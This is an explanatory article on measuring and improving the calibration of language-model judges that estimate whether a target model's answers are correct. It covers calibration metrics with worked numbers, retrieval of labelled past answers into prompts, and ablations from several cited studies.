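# Calibrating a Language Model's Judgements of Answer Correctness with Retrieved Labelled Examples

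## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model that answers a question can also estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. This estimate matters to anyone who has to use the answer without knowing whether it is correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) discusses the case of a programmer with a piece of generated code, who might accept it after a quick look if the model's confidence is high, review it carefully if the confidence is middling, and reject it if the confidence is low. This policy works only if the model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct, and in most measurements the confidence is too high.

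One remedy that requires no training is to retrieve earlier questions similar to the present one, put them in the prompt with the answers given and whether each was right, and then ask how likely the new answer is to be correct. The *target model* gives the answers, and the *judge*, which may be the same model, estimates whether they are correct. A *correctness label* marks a past answer as correct or incorrect. Any benefit the judge gets from the labelled examples comes from *in-context learning*, the use of examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests this remedy alongside several others and uses the wider term *correctness model* for any system that estimates the probability that a given answer to a given question is correct.

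### How far off the percentages are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied considerably between question sets. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

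To separate difficulty from subject matter, the same researchers built a task in which only the difficulty changes. The model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. With a margin of twenty years, the models stated 80.5% on average, and the real figure was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2%, and the real figure was 9.6%. The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than the real probability did.

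How miscalibrated models are depends on the questions. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 percentage points, and every model with a reported error has one of at least 20 points. Those questions were chosen because earlier models had failed them, so confidence on them is unusually likely to be misplaced. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a still wider gap for weaker models, whose mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on a ten-option test where they answered only 16 to 29% of questions correctly. By contrast, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that two recent models were close to calibrated on 99 trivia questions, of which each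 got more than 90% right.

Language models are overconfident partly because of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. It raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also widened the gap between the probabilities the models gave their answers and how often those answers were correct by about 13 points. The models also tend to be more confident in their own answers than in other people's, which adds to the overconfidence.

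### Two ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for a *stated confidence*, a probability of correctness that the judge writes out, such as "85%". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options.

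The other way uses token probabilities instead of a written number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the prompt shows a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is correct, the probability of the token "yes" or "true" can serve as the confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this quantity *P(True)* in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Tokens other than "true" and "false" may receive some of the probability, so Spiess and colleagues also computed a version that divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a probability of 0.60 and "false" has 0.20, the unadjusted figure is 0.60 and the adjusted one is 0.75.

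Stated confidence works with any model that returns text, while P(True) requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. But stated confidences are coarse. In the life-expectancy task, 91% of those from ordinary chat models were multiples of five.

Whether a stated percentage or P(True) is better calibrated depends on the setting. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT trivia questions and had it give an answer and a percentage together. The percentages had less than half the calibration error of P(True), which they estimated by asking repeatedly and counting the responses. When they asked for the percentage in a second step, after the answer, most of this advantage disappeared, and on science questions P(True) was better calibrated. The two-step method is closer to judging an existing answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found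 P(True) better calibrated for all six of their assistant models, but they asked about every option of each multiple-choice question. Three in four options were therefore wrong, which penalises any tendency to approve answers much more than a test on the models' chosen answers would.

A model's confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only this wording. Confidence shifted by 4 to 8 points on average, which moved between 4 and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

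### Before the answer or after it

A judge can give its confidence with or without seeing the answer, and the two estimates are of different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as

$$p_{\text{before}} = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the model's reasoning, $\hat{y}$ its answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in seven attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, 70% is the right confidence. After it there is one particular answer on the page, perhaps with a visible slip in the arithmetic, and a good judge should move away from 70% in one direction or the other.

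In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested seven models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The models' confidence was better calibrated after answering than before in nearly every setting, and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the improvements were mostly modest, with the largest in mathematics. Xiao and colleagues' prompt asks either whether a response is correct or whether a named model *will* respond correctly, and a result for one form may not hold for the other.

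### The definition and four measures

Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $c_i$ for its correctness label, 1 or 0. A judge is *calibrated* if

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p) = p \quad \text{for every value of } p.$$

A model's confidence is calibrated if 70% of the answers it assigns 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

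With a limited number of answers nobody can check this at every level, so the usual measure sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the observed share correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ their mean confidence. Ten groups are common, but papers form them differently. While ffrench-Constant and colleagues use groups of equal width, Meyer and colleagues use groups with equal numbers of answers. ECE depends on the grouping, so small differences between ECEs from different papers mean little.

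The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2.$$

If an answer is correct with probability $q$ and the judge outputs $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$, so any other output makes the expected score worse.

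A raw Brier score is hard to read alone, because it depends on how often the target model is right. Call that share the *base rate*, $b$. Someone who knew the base rate and nothing else could state it for every answer and would score $b(1-b)$. The *skill score* is the proportional improvement over that:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{b(1-b) - \text{Brier}}{b(1-b)}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that always states the base rate scores 0, and a judge that does worse than the base rate gets a negative score. Small positive scores can still be useful. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

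The last measure ignores the level of the numbers and looks only at their order. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{correct}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{correct}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The rule for ties has real effects when most stated confidences are round numbers.

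### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a judge gives 90% to five answers, of which three are correct, and 60% to five others, of which three are also correct.

The 90% group has a gap of 0.30 and the 60% group has none. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

For the Brier score, each correct answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a group total of 1.65. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, for a group total of 1.20. The combined total of 2.85 over ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.285. Six of the ten answers are correct, so always stating the base rate of 60% would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The skill score is therefore (0.24 − 0.285) / 0.24, or about −0.19.

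To compute AUROC, we pair each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the lower in 6, and the same in 12. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. The judge used two different confidence values, but answers with the higher value were no more likely to be correct.

Two other judges rate the same ten answers. One gives 60% confidence every time, and the other gives 90% for every correct answer and 80% for every wrong one.

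| Judge | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.285 | −0.19 | 0.5 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% if correct, 80% if wrong | 0.38 | 0.262 | −0.09 | 1 |

The judge that always states 60% has a perfect ECE but doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check. The judge with the worst ECE separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, so anyone who noticed the pattern could use it. Post-hoc calibration, a fitted formula that maps raw confidences to observed rates of correctness, would fully correct that judge's confidences. Applied to the judge that states either 90% or 60%, it would change every confidence to 60%.

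A low ECE alone therefore proves little. This matters for labelled examples because a handful of them can reveal roughly how often the target model is right. A judge that merely moved all its confidence scores towards that rate would greatly reduce its ECE but be no better at spotting a wrong answer. Only the skill score and AUROC can show whether the judge gained anything more.

Real models show the same split. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence once along with the answer and once in a separate call afterwards. Both sets of confidences ranked the answers well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.920, but the later set averaged 78% when 91% of the answers were right. Based on the published Brier scores, the skill is about 0.49 for the confidences given with the answers and −0.60 for the later ones. These figures are rough because only nine answers were wrong, but the difference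 is large.

The reference that a Brier score is compared with also matters. In ConfidenceBench, which has 200 four-option questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score at 0.103. Gemini was right more often, so it would already have scored well by always stating its base rate as its confidence. Measured against each model's own base rate, the published averages imply skill scores of about 0.44 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. Claude's remaining error (an ECE of 0.069) was on the side of underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of their fifteen models did worse than calibrated guessing, which scores 0.1875 because a random guesser is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence. But all fifteen models were right more than half the time, and only one of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did much worse than it would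 have by always stating its own base rate.

### An older use of the word

In research on in-context learning, "calibration" often has another, older meaning, which is measuring a model's bias towards certain answers and correcting for it. Suppose a prompt contains a few film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new one for the model to mark. The model may favour "positive" regardless of what the new review says, perhaps because the last example was positive. One way to measure this bias is to replace the new review with a placeholder such as "N/A". If the model gives the placeholder 70% positive and 30% negative, the researcher divides later probabilities by 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, then rescales them to add up to one. A review that the model first rated 60% positive is then about 39% positive, so its label changes to negative.

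That procedure corrects which label the model picks, and it works without any record of whether past answers were right. Calibration of confidence concerns how often answers given a certain percentage are correct. The two overlap in P(True), because a judge choosing between "yes" and "no" is a two-label classifier. A constant lean towards "yes" would look exactly like overconfidence. Cancelling the lean would lower every confidence without changing their order, so AUROC would not change.

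## How are labelled past answers retrieved and put in the prompt?

Xiao and colleagues describe the procedure most fully. They start from a *correctness record*, a collection of questions, the target model's answers and their correctness labels. For each new answer, they search the record for the most similar entries and copy these *retrieved examples* into the judge's prompt. The judge reads the examples and the new answer, reasons in writing, and finishes with a percentage. Spiess and colleagues did something similar for code, but used a different search method and P(True) instead of a written percentage.

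### Building the record

Xiao and colleagues took most of their questions from two public test sets, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and TriviaQA (general trivia). The target models wrote free-form responses instead of only picking a letter. Responses averaged 198 tokens on MMLU and about 70 on TriviaQA, but those with worked mathematics often exceeded 1,000 tokens. A separate grading model with the reference answers marked each response right or wrong, although the judge's prompt describes the labels as "human labeled".

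Each target model had its own record. About 70% of its labelled answers, close to 10,000, were available for retrieval, and another 25%, about 3,500, served as test cases. The two sets must not overlap. If a test case were in the record, the search would return it first, along with the label that the judge is supposed to estimate. Spiess and colleagues drew their examples from the same pool of code completions that they were judging, so they had to exclude each completion's own label when judging it.

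Unlike a test set, a product in daily use doesn't come with reference answers. For a coding assistant, Spiess and colleagues suggest logging the completions that users receive and labelling each one by whether the code passes its tests or whether the user accepts it.

### Finding similar entries

To search by meaning, a program first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. A small language model computes the numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. Xiao and colleagues stored their embeddings in Chroma, an open-source database built for this kind of search. They kept its default embedding model, which the database's documentation, Chroma's *Embedding Functions*, gives as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The search has three steps:

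1. Embed every entry in the record, including its question, response and label.
2. Embed the current question and response, which have no label yet.
3. Return the five entries whose embeddings are nearest to the current one.

By default, Chroma measures nearness by squared distance,

$$d(u, v) = \sum_j (u_j - v_j)^2,$$

where $u$ is the embedding of the current case and $v$ that of an entry. Many other systems rank examples by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. If all the embeddings have length 1, then $d(u,v) = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.2, a cosine of 0.5 gives a distance of 1, and the two measures put the entries in the same order.

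The search may use only the beginning of a long entry. By default, the embedding model drops anything beyond 256 word pieces, according to its documentation, which luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In an entry with a long calculation, the final answer and the label after it would fall beyond that limit. With the default settings, the search would therefore compare such entries mainly by their questions and the first lines of their responses. This is enough to find past questions on the same subject, but not past answers with the same mistake at the end.

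### What the prompt contains

The judge's prompt has six parts, in this order:

1. The task. The judge has to examine a named model's answers, and will see a stated number of that model's past answers with yes/no labels.
2. The order of work. The judge should analyse the current question and response first. If it is still unsure, it can look at the model's past performance on similar examples and adjust its estimate, depending on how relevant they are.
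3. The form of the reply, which is an analysis followed by a percentage after a fixed tag.
4. The retrieved examples, each with a number and a "distance".
5. The current question and the target model's response.
6. A reminder to give the percentage in exactly the required format.

The fixed tag lets a program find the percentage in the reply and record it as the judge's stated confidence.

Each retrieved example is a complete yes/no grading prompt, which Xiao and colleagues originally wrote to train correctness models and reused here. Each one repeats the target model's name and the instruction to reply "yes" or "no", and ends with the correct reply. The judge sees five of these examples and must then reply with a percentage, though none of them contains one. The examples show where the target model answered incorrectly, but not how overconfident the judge was about those answers.

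The "distance" shown with each example is ambiguous. According to the prompt, a lower number means a more similar example, but the paper's notes on reproducing the prompts define the number as the example's rank. A true distance could show that even the nearest entry in the record is unlike the current question, but a rank can't, because some entry always ranks first. A judge given only ranks has to read the examples to tell whether they are relevant.

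It makes sense for the judge to analyse the current answer first, because an arithmetic error makes that answer wrong however well the target model did on similar questions. But the judge is supposed to consult the past answers only if it is still unsure, and judges are usually overconfident. A judge that is wrongly confident after its first analysis would therefore not consult the past answers that might correct it. The past answers may still have some effect, because they come before the current answer in the prompt and can influence the analysis even if the judge never mentions them.

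In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $y$ the target model's full response, and $c$ its correctness label. The judge's estimates without and with examples are

$$p_{\text{without}} = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x, y), \qquad p_{\text{with}} = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x, y, E),$$

$$E = \{(x_1, y_1, c_1), \dots, (x_5, y_5, c_5)\},$$

where $E$ is the set of retrieved examples. Xiao and colleagues' prompt without examples also asks for a written analysis before the percentage. The two prompts differ mainly in the examples and the instructions about them, so a comparison between them doesn't confuse the effect of the examples with the effect of reasoning.

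Spiess and colleagues' judge, GPT-3.5, did no reasoning. Its prompt contained five past completions, each followed by a question about whether the code was correct, and then the true reply, "True" or "False". The current completion came with the same question and no reply. The confidence was the adjusted form of P(True). Because the labels are examples of the reply the judge has to give, they can shift its probabilities without any explicit argument about past performance.

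### An invented example

The case below is invented, with three examples instead of five and much shorter instructions than the real ones.

> Estimate whether Model T's latest answer is right. You will see three of its earlier answers, each marked yes or no. Consider the latest answer first, and use the earlier ones only if you are still unsure. End with a percentage.  
> Earlier answer (distance 1): In what year did women in Andorra gain the vote? Model T answered 1985. Correct: no.  
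> Earlier answer (distance 2): In what year did women in Monaco gain the vote? Model T answered 1945. Correct: no.  
> Earlier answer (distance 3): In what year did women in Switzerland gain the vote in federal elections? Model T answered 1971. Correct: yes.  
> Latest answer: In what year did women in Liechtenstein gain the vote in national elections? Model T answered 1976.

A judge might write, "Liechtenstein was one of the last countries in Europe to make this change, so a date in the 1970s or 1980s is plausible, but I can't confirm 1976. Model T was right about Switzerland but wrong about Andorra and Monaco, which are very small states like Liechtenstein. Probability correct: 35%."

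Suppose that without the examples, the same judge would have given the answer a 60% chance of being correct. The right year is 1984, so the answer is wrong, and the lower confidence reduces the squared error from 0.36 to about 0.12. If 1976 had been right, the same adjustment would have raised the squared error from 0.16 to about 0.42. The examples only showed that Model T had been unreliable on similar questions, not which year was right. Whether the adjustment reduces the average error over many cases depends on how consistently Model T is unreliable on such questions.

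### Word matching or embeddings

Spiess and colleagues searched by shared words, using a standard formula called BM25. It gives each entry $D$ a score for its match with the current text $Q$:

$$\text{score}(Q, D) = \sum_{t \in Q} \text{idf}(t)\, \frac{f(t, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t, D) + k_1\left(1 - \beta + \beta\,|D| / L\right)}.$$

Here $f(t, D)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the entry, $|D|$ is the entry's length, $L$ is the average length of an entry, and $k_1$ and $\beta$ are constants. The weight $\text{idf}(t)$ is large for words that few entries contain, so a shared rare word counts for much more than a shared common one. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and long entries do not score higher merely because they contain more words.

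Word matching suits code, because two pieces of code that use the same unusual function name often do related things. In ordinary prose, it would miss the connection between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but a good embedding model should place the two terms close together. Xiao and colleagues used only embeddings, and Spiess and colleagues compared BM25 only with randomly chosen examples, so their results don't show which kind of search finds better examples for a judge.

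Embeddings can also pick up the wrong kind of similarity. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports early experiments on choosing prompt examples by embedding. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten nearest examples in its prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. These examples were meant to help GPT-3 answer questions, not judge answers.

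Liu and colleagues' tests on film reviews show how much the embedding model matters. As a comparison, they classified each review as favourable or unfavourable without GPT-3, by a majority vote among the labels of the nearest reviews. With a general-purpose embedding model, the vote was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. With an embedding model further trained on review sentiment, it was right 92.5% of the time. The general-purpose model had presumably grouped the reviews by subject rather than by whether the reviewer liked the film.

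A correctness record could have the same problem, since two chemistry questions may be close in meaning even though one is easy for the target model and the other is hard. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises similarity search more generally for ignoring the model's existing knowledge, so that it often returns examples that resemble the current input but do little to change the model's output.

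Xiao and colleagues include the target model's response in the text they embed, which lets the search favour past cases in which the model answered in a similar way, for instance with a long derivation rather than a bare assertion. Embedding only the question would lose this benefit, but the search could then run before the target model had answered.

### How many examples, and in what order

Both studies of judges used five examples. That is fewer than the ten results the database returns by default, according to Chroma's *Query and Get*. Liu and colleagues used 2 to 64 examples for their own tasks. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they used only ten examples from TriviaQA because 64 didn't fit. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the number of examples now depends more on cost and relevance. Xiao and colleagues' five examples already make the prompt about five times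 as long, and every further example is less similar to the current case than the ones before it.

Liu and colleagues put the nearest example first. A robotics paper, *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), ordered its 20 examples from farthest to nearest, so that the best match came immediately before the current case. Xiao and colleagues' template numbers its five examples from 0. If it keeps the order of the search results, the best match comes first and the weakest comes immediately before the current question. The order could affect the judge's percentage, since language models are sometimes biased towards the label of the last example. Reversing the examples and asking again would be an easy way to check.

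### Whether to name the target model

Xiao and colleagues' prompts name the target model. They tested removing the name only in correctness models they had trained on the answers of several target models. Without it, accuracy at predicting whether an answer was correct fell from 78.9% to 76.3% and AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, while ECE stayed at 0.034. For this test they showed the correctness model only the letter of the chosen option, because the writing style of a full answer might have revealed which target model wrote it.

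The target model's name probably adds less when the prompt contains retrieved examples. All five examples come from that model, so they already show some of its strengths and weaknesses. The name can add only what the judge learned about the model during training, which may be nothing if the model is newer than the judge.

### Retrieving documents and retrieving phrases

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a model to use in its answer. A typical prompt, from *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), asks for accurate answers "based on the provided context", so the model is supposed to treat the retrieved text as true. A correctness record, by contrast, deliberately includes false answers and marks them as false. For the Liechtenstein question, a document search might find a page that gives the year as 1984, which would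 show whether Model T's answer is correct. The three past answers about other countries can only raise or lower the judge's estimate of how likely Model T is to be right.

A judge can also use retrieved documents. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assessed the causes that language models proposed for failures in Microsoft's cloud services, which were right in only 22 to 43% of cases. The judge, GPT-4, received similar past incidents with their actual causes. It first rated how much evidence these provided for judging the present incident, then rated the proposed cause. A fitted step combined the two ratings into one confidence score.

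Zhang and colleagues retrieved information about cloud failures, not about the models whose proposals they were judging. The same collection of incidents could therefore be used with any target model, and they designed their method to work without knowing which model had made a proposal. A correctness record, by contrast, describes one target model and may become inaccurate when a new version replaces it.

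*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) retrieves hedging phrases rather than labelled past answers, although its title suggests the same method. Its goal is for the wording of an answer to convey the right degree of confidence. The method first estimates how confident an answer sounds, then corrects that estimate with a post-hoc calibration formula fitted to correctness labels. Next, it searches a collection of hedging phrases for those that convey the corrected level of confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

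Yeh and colleagues built the collection by having a language model use each phrase in a range of statements and several other models rate how confident the statements sounded. The ratings for a phrase form a distribution, because readers differ over how much confidence a word like "probably" expresses. The search first shortlists phrases with about the right average rating, then picks those whose full distributions match most closely. If the original answer sounded 90% confident and the corrected figure was 60%, the search might return "probably", and "It was 1976" would become "It was probably 1976". The correctness labels affect only the calibration formula, and the model that rewrites the answer is never given a labelled past answer.

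## What can a labelled past answer tell the judge?

In the invented Liechtenstein case, the judge lowered its confidence because Model T had been wrong about two other very small states. Labelled examples can help in other ways too, because they carry up to four kinds of information.

The simplest thing the judge can learn from labelled past answers is the target model's base rate, or how often it is right. Judges are usually overconfident, so seeing that two of five past answers were wrong would be a useful warning even if those answers were unrelated to the current question.

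Examples can also show how often the target model is right on this type of question. Model T might be right 80% of the time overall but only 30% on dates in the history of very small countries.

Some examples contain facts that help show whether the current answer is correct. Suppose the record includes a question about which European country was the last to let women vote in national elections, and the answer "Liechtenstein, in 1984" is labelled "correct". The judge can then reject the current answer, 1976, regardless of Model T's general reliability. A past answer labelled "wrong" usually helps less, because it rules out only one possibility.

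Finally, the labels show how strict the marking is. Xiao and colleagues had target models turn questions into database queries, and counted a query as correct only if it exactly matched a reference query under their comparison. A judge that accepted any working query would approve too many. An untrained judge's P(True) ranked Llama3.1-8B's queries well, with an AUROC of 0.891, but its ECE was 0.352. A correctness model trained on labelled queries ranked them only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.901, but its ECE was just 0.028. The labels had mostly corrected the overall level of confidence. However, a strict marking rule and a weak target model both lower the base rate of correct answers, so these figures don't show which of the two the correctness model had learned about.

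### Telling the four apart

If retrieved examples improve a judge's confidence, researchers still need to test which information the judge used. They can do this by removing some of the information from the examples and keeping the rest.

| Examples in the prompt | Base rate | Success on this type of question | Useful facts | Marking standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, own labels | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes |
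| Random, labels shuffled among them | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Retrieved, own labels | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieved, labels shuffled among them | Partly | Yes | Weakened | No |
| Retrieved, labels copied from random entries | Yes | No | Weakened | No |
| Retrieved, no labels | No | No | Weakened | No |

To isolate the effect of the marking standard, researchers can give the judge random examples with their own labels, then shuffle the labels among the same examples. Shuffling keeps the number of answers labelled correct the same and removes only the link between each answer and its label. Comparing the shuffled version with a prompt that has no examples gives the effect of the base rate, plus any effect of seeing the format. A simpler way to test the base rate is to state it in the prompt.

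The test for question type keeps the five retrieved examples and either shuffles their labels or replaces them with labels from random entries. Both changes scramble which answers are marked right, but only shuffling preserves how many were right on this type of question. The test for facts removes all the labels and compares retrieved examples with random ones. This understates the value of facts, because a judge can rely on a past answer much more when it is labelled correct.

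Shuffling the labels has its own problems. It changes nothing when all five labels agree, which happens in about a third of random sets if the base rate is 80%. It also adds false information by labelling some wrong answers "correct", and a judge that relies on those labels is worse informed than one that has none.

Xiao and colleagues compared retrieved examples only with no examples, so their results can't separate the effects of the base rate, the marking standard, question type and facts. Spiess and colleagues compared retrieved examples with random ones, which controls for the base rate and the marking standard but doesn't separate the effect of question type from that of facts.

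### How far five labels should move the judge

Suppose a judge starts with confidence $p$ and then sees $k$ retrieved examples, of which $m$ are correct. A simple model of the ideal adjustment is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{s\,p + m}{s + k},$$

where $s$ is the weight of the starting confidence, measured in examples. The formula treats the starting confidence as if it came from $s$ earlier answers, a share $p$ of them correct, and pools these with the $k$ new ones.

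With $p = 0.8$, $s = 5$ and one correct answer among five neighbours, the new confidence is (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5. This is halfway between the judge's 0.8 and the neighbours' 0.2 because the two have equal weight. With $s = 20$ the new confidence would be 0.68, and with $s = 1$ it would be 0.3. At $s = 0$ it is just the share of correct neighbours, which can be computed without the judge.

The formula comes from a standard Bayesian method, which *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) applies to coin flips. A person unsure how often a coin lands heads can describe that uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each head adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each tail adds 1 to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ starts at $sp$ and $\beta$ at $s(1-p)$, the updated mean is the formula above, with correct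 answers in place of heads.

The right value of $s$ depends on how much the target model's success varies between types of question. Take all the answers to which the judge would give 80%, and suppose that the true success rates for their types have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around 0.8. Then

$$s = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2} - 1.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.16, $s$ is about 5. If $\sigma$ is 0.08, $s$ is 24, and one correct answer out of five should lower the confidence only from 0.80 to 0.70. The formula assumes that the retrieved examples are of the same type as the current case, so loosely related ones should each count as less than one example.

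Five labels are a very small sample. If the target model is right on a share $q$ of questions of some type, the share correct among $k$ examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}},$$

which is about 0.18 for $q = 0.8$ and $k = 5$. A model that is right 80% of the time will get all five right in 33% of samples, four right in 41%, and three or fewer in 26%. Three out of five is also a common result for a model that is right only half the time (31% of samples, against 20% for the better model), so it is weak evidence either way. Halving the standard error would take twenty examples.

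This noise can make a judge's probabilities less accurate than the base rate. Suppose every type of question has the same 80% success rate, and a judge outputs the share correct among its five examples. Its expected Brier score is 0.192, against 0.16 for always giving the base rate, which is a skill score of −0.2. Using the formula with $s = 5$ raises the skill score to −0.05. If the success rate instead varies between types with a standard deviation of 0.16, the formula gives a skill score of about +0.08, and unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.16. These figures assume a judge that starts from 80% for every answer. To do much better, the judge has to use information from the answer itself.

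### When the judge should ignore the record

Suppose the target model answers that 17 × 23 = 391, and the judge does the multiplication and gets the same result. The answer is correct, even if the target model got its last five multiplications wrong. In symbols,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid x, y, E) = \Pr(c = 1 \mid x, y) = 1.$$

A judge that still used the formula with $s = 5$, after seeing one correct answer out of five, would needlessly lower its confidence from 1 to 0.6 and add 0.16 to its squared error. The value of $s$ should therefore be very large when the judge can check the answer and small when the judge is guessing.

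We can treat the record as setting the starting odds that an answer is correct, and the judge's examination of the answer as multiplying those odds. If the target model is right on 30% of questions of this type, the starting odds are 3 to 7. If the judge then finds evidence that is ten times as likely when the answer is correct as when it is wrong, the odds become 30 to 7, a probability of 81%. From a starting rate of 80%, the same evidence would give 98%, so the record makes a real difference here. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely when the answer is correct, the two results would be 99.8% and 99.98%, and the record would hardly matter.

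An overconfident judge, which treats weak evidence as strong, will give the record too little weight.

### How much the question alone reveals

Xiao and colleagues measured how much each part of the current case helps a correctness model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions were correct. They trained some versions only on Llama3.1-8B's labelled answers, and others on labelled answers from eight target models, including Llama3.1-8B. Accuracy here is the share of the correctness model's predictions that are right.

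| Input | Accuracy, trained on one target | Accuracy, trained on eight | AUROC, trained on one target | AUROC, trained on eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | .704 | .720 | .735 | .781 |
| Question and chosen option | .745 | .789 | .810 | .852 |
| Question and full response | .792 | .820 | .857 | .890 |

A correctness model that sees only the question can learn only which questions the target model tends to get right, so the top row measures the base rate and question type together. Adding the chosen option lets the correctness model use its own knowledge of the subject. The eight-target version gained more from this step, 6.9 points against 4.1, which suggests that skill at spotting wrong options carries over between targets.

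The researchers attribute the gain from the full response to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than "4". But full responses also contain the target model's working, where a correctness model may have found mistakes. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of hesitant wording from the effect of visible errors.

The accuracy figures for the question alone are less impressive when compared with always predicting "correct", a fairer baseline than random guessing. The paper describes them as 22 points above random, which appears to mean 72% compared with a coin flip. But Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be right 78.8% of the time. Three question-only correctness models did about the same, with accuracies of 78.4, 78.4 and 79.1%.

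The question alone still helps rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. For Qwen2.5-72B, which answered 83.5% correctly, question-only models were slightly less accurate than the simple rule, but their AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.76. They could distinguish harder questions from easier ones, though they seldom rated a question so hard that the answer was more likely to be incorrect than correct.

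The ablation suggests that prompts should show the judge the target model's full response, not just its final choice. Accuracy and AUROC both rose considerably once the correctness model could read the answer, which suggests that a record of similar questions can supply only part of what a good judge needs.

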